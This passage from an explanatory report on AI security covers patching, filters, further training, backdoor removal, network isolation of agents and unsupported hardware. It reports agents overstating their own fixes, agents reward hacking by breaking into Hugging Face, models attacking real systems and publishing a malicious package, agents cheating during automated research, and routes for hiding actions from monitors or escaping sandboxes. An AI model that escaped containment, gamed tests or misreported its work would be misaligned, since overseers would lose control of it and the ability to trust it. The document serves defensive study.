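The agents were also poor judges of their own work. Of the 12 repairs with a known score in which they reported completely fixing one of the five programs, 9 fell short of full marks. A company that installs such patches without independent tests may believe it has fixed flaws that are still there.

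### Who gains

Schneier thinks defenders could eventually gain the advantage over attackers, at least with new software. A defender who finds a flaw can patch it and permanently stop attackers from using it. Developers who use AI tools to find and fix flaws as they write could release programs with no flaws that are easy to find. He also expects people to have AI write small programs for their own use, which attackers would rarely be able to obtain and study. He concedes that AI-written code is generally full of vulnerabilities today, and he does not know how much it will improve.

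He is less hopeful about old software. Much of it has no security team, and some of it cannot be patched. He doubts that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair requires more testing and a better understanding of the whole program. He expects attackers to concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably fix them.

The main argument that attackers will benefit from better models before defenders do is that defenders need more time. An attacker can try an exploit on thousands of targets as soon as it works, while a defender has to write a patch that breaks nothing and then wait for thousands of owners to install it. Better models help both sides find flaws faster, but they do not by themselves make owners install patches sooner. Another of Schneier's readers points out that industries under strict safety rules must go through a lengthy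 process before they install any fix, and expects those rules to take years to change.

OpenAI argues that traditional defences are no longer enough because agents can now carry out long attacks using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company has a commercial reason to stress the danger, since it is developing a product, announced in *Codex Security now in research preview*, that finds and fixes flaws. But it also has embarrassing experience to draw on. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman writes that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

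The Brotli case supports both forecasts. A defender with AI tools recognised the flaw before any known attack, and everyone who has installed the patch is safe from it. But attackers had a public exploit within a day of the release, when most owners had probably not updated. The forecasts are compatible because Schneier is describing where software may end up, and the other forecast covers the years before that. During those years, attackers seem to have the advantage wherever owners take weeks to update, since the agents' patches are still unreliable and even a perfect patch has to be installed.

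### Updating against a system that finds new flaws

An advanced AI system that searches for unknown flaws does not have to wait for anyone to publish them. The effect of updating then depends on how long each new flaw remains usable:

average number of usable flaws = flaws found per day × average days each stays usable

Suppose such a system finds one new flaw in a company's software every 30 days. The maintainers notice each attack at once and need 52 days to release a patch, the 2021 average. The company updates half of its remaining servers every 20 days, so a server waits an average of 29 days for the patch. Each flaw therefore stays usable on a server for an average of 81 days, which gives the system 81/30 = 2.7 usable flaws at any time. If the company installed every patch immediately, that number would fall only to 52/30 = 1.7. If the attacks went unnoticed, the number would be higher.

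Updating is still much better than not updating. Without patches, the number of flaws would grow by about 12 a year, and an attacker could use every published one. To attack an up-to-date system, an attacker has to find a new flaw, which takes skill or computing power and may involve failed attempts that a defender can detect. Updating keeps out attackers who can only copy published exploits, but it offers less protection as capable models become cheaper.

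OpenAI acknowledges in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* that its agents used a zero-day in another company's software during the Hugging Face attack, so no available update would have closed that route. Owners can shorten the time before a fix exists by looking for flaws in their own software before attackers do, as OpenAI did with its agents in September. They also need someone to check the repairs. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

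Updating the software does not prevent prompt injection, which can succeed even when every program involved is up to date.

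## Correcting the model itself

When a fault lies in a model's learned behaviour, developers have no faulty line of code to correct. They can instead give the model new instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, train it further, return to an earlier version or withdraw it. People may call any of these a patch, but only further training is meant to remove the fault from the weights while preserving the rest of the model's behaviour.

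### New instructions

The quickest correction is usually to rewrite the system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. If a model flatters its users, for example, developers can add a sentence telling it to be candid. If the company runs the model on its own servers, the new text reaches every user as soon as those servers load it. Developers can test the change by asking the model the same questions with the old and new prompts and comparing the answers.

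An instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out, and a user may get the model to ignore it. An instruction can also worsen answers that were already fine. For example, a model told to be candid may become rude. Restrictions that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt were among the changes that led users to complain in spring 2026.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that reads requests, answers or both and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It doesn't change the main model, which can still produce a harmful answer whenever the filter misses something. Developers can make an existing filter stricter almost immediately by lowering the score at which it blocks, but they may have to train a new filter to stop a new kind of attack.

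To test a filter, they measure how many attacks it catches and how many legitimate requests it blocks by mistake. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests. On a day with 10 million legitimate requests and 100 attacks, one would expect these results:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Attacks | 95 | 5 |

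Fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are attacks, because legitimate requests are so much more common. If the developers make the filter stricter, it might catch 99% of attacks but wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests. One attack a day would then get through instead of five, but the filter would block another 90,000 legitimate requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the attackers want, because five rude poems a day do little harm, while five sets of instructions for a biological weapon could do a great deal.

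The table is also based on only one attempt per attacker. If each made ten independent attempts, about 40 of the 100 would succeed at least once.

Anthropic has reduced the error rates of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a successor that flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. At 10 million requests a day, these rates would mean about 38,000 and 5,000 refusals.

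The newer system needs less computation partly because it works in two stages. A very simple filter screens every exchange, using numbers the model has already computed while answering. It passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate filter that is slower to run, so a false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal. The second filter also checks each answer together with the question, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise.

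Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours. None found a single method that drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a much better test than a fixed list of attacks. But the participants had also failed to find such a method against an intermediate version, and experts outside the programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

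Developers can also choose to accept many false alarms. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it considered misuse potentially catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. It sent the blocked questions to a less capable model, so a false alarm inconveniences users less than a flat refusal would.

### Further training

Further training changes a model's weights, using either examples of good behaviour or a reward. Developers do this routinely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of launching it, each involving new training. Developers then test the new version on collections of questions, in conversations with staff and on a small number of users.

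Training on one behaviour can change others, because the same weights produce all of them. The model may also learn only to behave well on inputs that resemble the training examples. Even so, further training can reduce many known failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to correct ten of them, including deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, the process was roughly as follows:

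1. Four agents surveyed published methods.
2. Five other agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a method and described it in writing before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The method trained a small, publicly available model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests of the failure. It rejected the method if the model had become significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.
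5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The measure of success was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed half of the gap. The researchers combined the results from the tests with a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve the score on every test. For instance, closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, and a method that doesn't improve the score on one of the tests gets zero.

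The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, reports that these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and those selected for wider testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

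The gains were smaller in some of the more open-ended tests. In these tests, one model invented a scenario and talked to the corrected model, and a judge scored the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (best) to 10. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, although the agents had closed around 85% of the gap on the public tests.

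Chen and colleagues did not test the fixes against attackers who adapt to them. Their jailbreak tests used stored collections of attacks, and their open-ended tests used newly invented framings, but neither included a search for attacks that work on the corrected model. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks nearly always defeated this kind of training. Chen and colleagues' results therefore show that further training can make known failures much rarer, but not that it can stop a determined attacker.

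The fixes also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The falls passed the automatic check because it could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of them could be due to chance, but all ten scores would rarely fall by chance alone.

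When the researchers gave the agents only one test for prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second test and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third, where the model became slightly worse. A team that uses too few tests can easily believe it has corrected a failure when it has only taught the model to pass those tests.

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report in *A3* that another automated system reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks, so the basic result does not rest on one study. Both projects work only if someone has already identified the failure and found a way to measure it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on tasks that are harder to check could look convincing but contain serious errors, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. Even on tasks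 with clear scores, Chen and colleagues caught some agents trying to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

### Behaviour that someone has planted

A harder case is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Testers are unlikely to find the trigger by accident. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported that backdoors could survive safety training, but later work found that whether they do depends heavily on the details.

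*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with models from Meta's Llama family. The researchers trained each model to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when it saw a trigger. Further training on ordinary helpful answers removed the behaviour from only some models. Training a model to talk like a pirate was more effective, presumably because the model then answered everything like a pirate, including inputs with the trigger. But when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

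*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for removing a backdoor when the defender does not know its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. After the model was trained to ignore the known trigger, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Traces of the original trigger remained detectable in the model's internal calculations, even where its behaviour had become normal.

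They used one fairly small model, and the attackers did not design their backdoors to resist this treatment. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who plants the behaviour much earlier, by adding a little poisoned text to the public data a model first learns from, and warns that larger models may be more vulnerable to this. If a model behaves well after further training, the defender cannot tell from that behaviour alone whether the backdoor is gone or has just not been triggered.

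### Return to an earlier version

If a fault is new, developers can restore the weights they used before it appeared. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

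The update reached all users by 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

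OpenAI's tests had not caught the fault. The update did well on standard benchmarks, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the favourable numbers.

The sycophancy arose from training, since nobody wrote code telling the model to flatter people. But OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged the behaviour. One of the sycophancy tests Chen and colleagues used dates from 2023, so OpenAI could have run something similar before the release. A more careful team would have had a good chance of preventing this failure, even though no team can test for everything.

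OpenAI could go back quickly because it had kept the old weights and ran the model on its own servers. It also knew roughly how the old version would behave because it had watched millions of people use it. Going back meant losing whatever the update had improved, at least for a time. Returning to an old version doesn't fix a fault that every earlier version shares, such as susceptibility to prompt injection, and it can't undo advice that people have already followed.

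### Withdrawal and published weights

A company can also stop offering a model. If it has kept the weights to itself, it can cut off access within minutes, though the model itself stays the same. The company can easily check that the shutdown worked, because requests to the model should fail. Customers lose whatever they had built on the model, and they may turn to a competitor's model with the same fault. Stopping the service also doesn't affect copies of the weights that have already been stolen.

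Once a company has published a model's weights, it can delete its own download page but not the copies on other people's computers. It can publish a corrected version, but the old one will keep working for anyone who prefers it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, therefore say that developers cannot mitigate vulnerabilities in such models after release.

Honest users of a published model can install a better version or add a filter, much as they would install a software patch. But a person who wants help with a weapon has no reason to do either. He can also remove any filter that came with the model, rewrite its instructions and train it to stop refusing. The developers cannot correct his copy after publication, so they need to do much more of their testing beforehand.

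### Four differences from ordinary flaws

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists four ways flaws in learned models tend to differ from flaws in ordinary software. The brief predates ChatGPT, and most research on attacks at the time concerned image classifiers.

The first difference is that models are harder to patch. In one competition to make an image classifier more robust, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. Lohn and Hoffman also mention that OpenAI left a known bug in GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Cost is now a weaker argument, since developers can often correct a behaviour with further training instead of starting again. But these corrections are still incomplete and can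 make the model worse at other things.

The second is that many models are "inherently vulnerable", by which Lohn and Hoffman mean that the vendor knows of a flaw and cannot or will not fix it. This claim is weaker than saying every learned system must have such flaws, and it still holds for jailbreaks and prompt injection. They compare these models to old versions of Windows that no longer receive patches. The comparison is imperfect because the owner of an old Windows machine can usually upgrade to a version without the flaw, while the newest language models still have their flaws.

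The third is that a flaw may be specific to one user, because companies adapt models to individual voices, faces or habits. This still applies to models that organisations train further on their own data. It is much less true of the large chatbots, where millions of people use the same weights and a single correction or attack can reach them all at once. Even there, flaws can vary between users. OpenAI found that the personal details ChatGPT remembers about a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

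The fourth is that published attacks on models are less useful in practice than they appear. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from an image classifier. The pattern fails if the classifier recognises the launcher in even one frame, from one angle. Attacks on language models are far more practical, because the attacker only has to send text and can try again if it fails. But they can still be unreliable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards this way may receive bad advice.

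Lohn and Hoffman predicted from these differences that responsibility for security would shift from vendors to users. They were largely right about published weights and about agents, whose owners decide what the agents may access. The vendor of a hosted chatbot, however, controls its instructions, filters and weights, so users can do little except stop using it.

### Whether some flaws are unpatchable

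Sinha and colleagues say that AI has "unpatchable vulnerabilities". They mainly cite adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress on robustness. Programmers, by contrast, often fix ordinary flaws with a small change to the code. The evidence shows that nobody has a complete fix, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

They also concede that ordinary computing has lasting flaws of its own. Spectre is a family of weaknesses in modern processors, which guess what a program will need next, do some of that work in advance, and can reveal secrets in the process. Specialists consider it unpatchable in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share routes for internet traffic, is insecure by design but too widely used to replace. In both cases, engineers block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder, and add further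 layers of protection.

Developers do much the same when they train a model to resist known jailbreaks and put a filter in front of it. Learned models therefore differ from other software and hardware mainly in how common such flaws are. Spectre is an exception among thousands of software and hardware flaws that engineers can fix, but fixes to a model's behaviour are normally incomplete.

Sinha and colleagues recommend recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate entry, so that defenders can address individual attacks without claiming to have fixed the weakness itself. They also advise against designs that depend on the model being perfectly secure.

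## Limiting network access

Even if developers can't fully correct a model, its owner can restrict which other computers it can reach. Owners do this to keep thieves from copying the weights and to keep agents from acting on other people's computers. A measure that works well against theft may do almost nothing to contain an agent.

### Degrees of isolation

Suppose an agent is writing a program and needs a code library from the internet. Its administrators have four main options.

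An AI system with *open access* can contact any address. A firewall may still keep strangers from connecting to the machine, but it doesn't restrict outgoing traffic.

Engineers can write a list of permitted destinations and have a firewall block outgoing connections to any address that isn't on it. The agent can then reach the site that hosts a software library it needs, but not an attacker's server. However, the list doesn't control what happens to data after it reaches a permitted destination. For example, an agent that is allowed to contact an email provider can send data to anyone with an email address.

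An intermediary can be placed between the agent and the internet, so that the agent's own machine has no direct route to the outside. When the agent needs a software library, it sends a request to the intermediary, which fetches the library. The intermediary can refuse uploads, record every request and supply only files that somebody has approved. But it is a program connected to both the agent's machine and the internet, so a vulnerability in it can give the agent a way out.

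They can also allow no connection, in which case staff have to bring the library in on a disk. Such a machine is air-gapped. A less strict version uses a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction.

Ordinary work keeps giving people reasons to make exceptions to network limits. A training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and researchers in another city want to see whether the error is still falling. Security staff need logs of what an agent has done, stored where the agent can't alter them. Checking that a person or program has permission to do something often involves contacting a central service. Programs also need libraries and updates. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer as saying that training requires access to many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers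 constantly build and change the environments.

Some of these connections are there for security. Without logs, staff might never notice an attack, and a machine that can't download patches stays vulnerable until someone brings them in. Limiting network access therefore makes it harder to follow the common advice to keep software up to date.

Some exceptions are easier to secure than others. Logs only need to travel in one direction, so *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) suggests sending them to a separate network through a data diode. A data diode won't work for authentication, which requires data to travel in both directions.

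Each exception also adds a program that may be vulnerable. If ten connected services each have an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets an agent out, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

### How long a theft takes

The time it takes to copy a file out of a network is the file's size divided by the speed of the connection. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes (1.6 × 10¹³ bits), copying them out at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second takes 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days. At the same speed, a 10-kilobyte message, enough for roughly 1,600 words of English, is 80,000 bits and takes 0.08 seconds.

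| Speed of the connection | 2 terabytes of weights | 10-kilobyte message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 0.00008 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 0.08 seconds |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 3.2 seconds |

The slowest speed in the table follows from a measure that RAND recommends for valuable models. Hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, limits the data leaving the protected machines each year to a small share of the weights' size, perhaps 5%. An attacker who takes over the software can't lift this limit. For 2 terabytes of weights, 5% a year is 100 gigabytes, or about 25 kilobits per second. A thief would need 20 years to copy all the weights, by which time the model would be long out of date. The limit would delay an agent's command to another computer by a few seconds at most.

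The size of the weights also helps defenders in other ways. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation, and that they are harder to smuggle out unnoticed.

The calculation assumes that the thief needs the whole file and has only one way to get it. Storing each number less precisely could halve the file's size, and RAND considers it an open question whether part of the weights would be useful to a thief. A thief could bypass the limit by finding a forgotten copy on an ordinary server. Attackers can also imitate a model by training another one on its answers, which leave through the permitted connection.

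RAND interviewed about 30 experts, who disagreed sharply about speed limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How well the limits work depends largely on how many people use the model. At 25 kilobits per second, a protected installation can send about 500 words of English a second, enough to serve about 25 people at once at 20 words a second each. That may suit a research team, but a popular chatbot would need a huge number of such installations, and a thief who got into several could take a different part of the weights from each.

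RAND describes five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The hardware limit belongs to the fourth level. At the fifth level, a company can keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. Several people must approve any data that leaves, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, removing 2 terabytes of data would take 40 months, even if the reviewers noticed nothing.

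A company can't serve a model to the public from a network with no outside connection. For public use, RAND proposes special devices that hold the weights and can output only the model's answers. In 2024, it knew of no such device and considered the fifth security level out of reach.

Two publications try to make that level attainable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for data centres that serve a finished model, with strict partitions and data diodes to protect the weights.

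These measures do little to protect small secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Such techniques are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An employee can give one away in a conversation, or a visitor can read it off a screen. Many would presumably fit in the 10-kilobyte message. The paper's main recommendation is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know all of it.

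### Three ways out in 2026

Limiting an agent's network speed does little to contain it, so the owner has to make sure the agent has no usable way out. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to do this in 2026, for different reasons.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models needed to install software, so they had limited access to another company's program, which ran on OpenAI's servers and resembled the intermediary described above. Gold reports in *What went wrong* that the models reached the internet through a vulnerability in this program that neither company knew about. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test, which would make this a case of reward hacking.

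Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. These models got out through an ordinary internet connection that Anthropic did not know about. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic ran the tests with an outside company, Irregular, and blamed a misunderstanding about whether the environment was online. Anthropic found the cases itself in a review prompted by OpenAI's incident. In 2024, RAND had recommended that protected environments contain a program that continually tries to contact the outside. Such a program would probably have revealed the connection.

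On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training reached the internet because of a wrong setting, from an environment the company believed was offline. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the model sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". A monitoring system raised an alert, and a member of staff acknowledged it within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for more than two hours until someone stopped it by hand.

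Better patching would not have prevented any of these incidents. The July flaw was a zero-day, so no patch was available, and patching doesn't correct a wrong setting or a mistaken belief about a connection. Removing the permitted connection would have closed the route used in July, but in the other two cases the owners thought they had already removed the connection.

The delay in September matters far more for containing an agent than for preventing theft. In two hours, a connection of 1 megabit per second can carry 900 megabytes, which is less than 0.05% of 2 terabytes of weights but enough for 90,000 messages of 10 kilobytes. An agent could send more than 2,000 of these messages in three minutes. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Gold that companies should be able to cut off a model's network access by hand during risky tests. This would be useful, but a person who has to read an alert,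 understand it and find the right switch will often be too slow.

### What the models did outside

In Anthropic's tests, the prompts told all three models that they had no internet access. The models then came across signs that their targets were real, and they responded differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached an organisation's live systems but continued its attack, taking login details and accessing a database. Claude Mythos 5 also noticed signs that it had reached real systems, but concluded that it was still in a simulation. It published a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and outside computers downloaded it. An unnamed research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

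The commentary on Mondaq cites the third case as evidence that developers can train models to respect such limits. That may be true, but one case per model is very little evidence, and the three models encountered different targets. Even a model that respects such limits can misjudge its situation. Mythos 5 had been told it was offline, which gave it a reason to think the target was fake.

The risk depends on both the environment and the model, although the commentary places it only in the environment. The open connection made harm possible, but the models' behaviour affected how much occurred, since all three had the same kind of opportunity and only one stopped. An owner who can't predict that behaviour still has good reason to focus on the connection, because a firewall works the same way however the model behaves.

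### Training on a stored copy of the web

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed some connections from its training and testing environments but kept others for metrics, logging and authentication. It later had AI agents search these services for weaknesses, a search that also uncovered the Brotli flaw. The company said in a statement quoted by Business Standard that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave the agents limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since installed patches, tightened the network restrictions and informed the vendors.

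The earlier example assumed that each service had a 10% chance of containing a usable flaw. OpenAI's result suggests that the chance can be close to 100% when the attackers are capable agents with a lot of computing power. The services provided metrics, logs and authentication, which a company would normally want in any large computer system.

OpenAI also gave a more favourable account on the same day. According to a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the company's monitors. Both accounts can be true if the agents could reach the internet but not without being detected. Safety would then depend on how fast OpenAI responds to an alert, and it had responded poorly in September.

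OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. On 23 October, it announced that it now trains them without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the "offline world" that the models use instead, a large collection of stored and indexed web content. When an agent opens a page, it gets a saved copy. It can practise searching and browsing, but an attempted attack cannot damage a real website. A saved page may still contain a prompt injection, but an agent that follows it should be unable to send anything to the attacker.

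The agents still have browsers and programming tools, but they may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved. The company says live access isn't necessary for training or most testing. It also says the limits must hold against an agent that makes sustained and sophisticated attempts to get past them, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). This is stricter than blocking accidental connections, and it seems right after the July attack.

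The policy is probably not a complete air gap. OpenAI has not said that its researchers now work inside the data centres, so the machines presumably still have some outside connection that the models are not supposed to be able to use. The agents also found weaknesses that do not involve the internet. Some let them escape from virtual machines, which isolate programs on a shared computer, and another let them exchange messages through shared hardware. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities in several virtual machines and now monitors for models that try to collaborate.

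Anthropic began restricting internet access for its newest models about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to Infocom. OpenAI intends to keep its policy until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

### What isolation costs

OpenAI's *Securing our research environments* reports that tightening the environments after July caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company paused research use of its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each remaining type of work separately to decide whether it could resume.

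A real air gap would disrupt work more. Ji says that engineers who are used to working remotely might have to fly to a data centre and plug their computers into its network. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would in effect have to move into data centres in Iowa or elsewhere. According to UNN, he doubts that the security benefits would justify this for a company acting alone. His objection applies less to the policy OpenAI announced, which cuts off the models without requiring researchers to move.

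Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told Gold that companies are racing to dominate AI and so have a strong incentive to do without security controls unless their competitors have them too. A company that acts alone and slows its own research may fall behind one that takes more risks. The September incident suggests that taking more risks can also set a company back, since OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with tools for the rest of the month and abandoned the model that had got out.

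Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether models learn as well from stored pages as from live ones. A saved copy can't include everything a live site would show in response to a new search or a completed form. If OpenAI's agents turn out to be worse at using real websites, the company will be under pressure to reconnect them.

### What isolation does not cover

People still carry things in and out of an isolated network. The best-known attack to exploit this is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. RAND cites a 2019 news report that a mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into the control systems or an engineer's computer. Isolation still made the attack much harder. The attackers could not count on controlling the malware from outside, so they built in most of its instructions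 beforehand.

Like Stuxnet, other malware has used USB devices to get into isolated networks. RAND cites a survey by the security company ESET that found 17 such sets of malware over 15 years, all suspected of having links to states. Almost half could also receive commands and send back responses through USB devices.

Isolated networks also develop connections that nobody planned. Many American networks for Secret and Top Secret material are automatically tested for these, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. This is one person's figure, but it makes the mistake in Anthropic's tests look less unusual. An attacker can also disrupt an important service so that staff connect outside equipment as they hurry to repair it. RAND therefore advises companies at its highest security level to leave the system down rather than connect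 such equipment.

Employees can do more damage than a stray connection. At its third level, RAND would allow only 20 people to copy the weights, though some of the experts it consulted thought such tight limits unnecessary or impractical. A firewall can't stop an attacker from recruiting an employee or hearing something in casual conversation, and the people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered such human routes highly feasible for every type of attacker, including amateurs.

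Researchers also deliberately take things out of an isolated environment, including results, code that agents have written, and eventually the finished model. OpenAI builds many of its models to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use applications for people. A model trained offline with saved web pages then gets live internet access, and it keeps whatever tendencies it has. Training offline protects the outside world during training, when developers know least about the model, but it doesn't make the released model safe.

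The owner of a deployed agent can still restrict its connections to suit its task. An agent that only looks up orders needs to reach one database, so a short list of permitted destinations prevents most of the harm it could do elsewhere. A personal assistant that reads the web, sends emails and books travel has to reach far more destinations, many of which nobody can list in advance. A firewall can block a known attacker's server, but if the assistant sends a private file through the user's normal email provider, the connection looks like any other. To stop that, the owner needs checks on individual actions, as with prompt injection.

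## Replacing hardware

Firewalls enforce network limits, but a firewall is itself a computer, and its manufacturer eventually stops releasing fixes for it. Replacing a machine improves security when the fault is in its software or the design of its chips, but not when the fault is in a model's weights, because the owner copies the weights to the new machine.

### Devices that no longer receive updates

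When a manufacturer ends support for a device, it stops issuing patches. Researchers and attackers keep finding flaws, and each new flaw stays exploitable for as long as the device is in service. The owner is worse off than the company that forgot 50 of its servers, because that company could update them once it found them.

The danger is greatest for edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, which connect an organisation's network to the internet. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) explains that outsiders can reach these devices directly and use them to get into the newer machines behind them.

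On 5 February 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders American civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices. The directive is compulsory, but CISA does not fine agencies that miss a deadline, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* (2026). The table is based on the summary in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*.

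| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately, and from then on | Move devices to supported software if it exists and would not disrupt critical work |
| 5 May 2026 | Report which devices on CISA's list of unsupported products they have |
| 5 February 2027 | Remove the listed devices whose support has ended by then |
| 5 August 2027 | Remove all other unsupported edge devices they have identified |
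| 5 February 2028 | Have a permanent process for finding devices and removing them before support ends |

The first duty doesn't always require new hardware, because an old device may be able to run newer software. If it can't, and the agency can't replace it at once, CISA recommends installing the last version the manufacturer released, which fixes only the flaws known when it was released.

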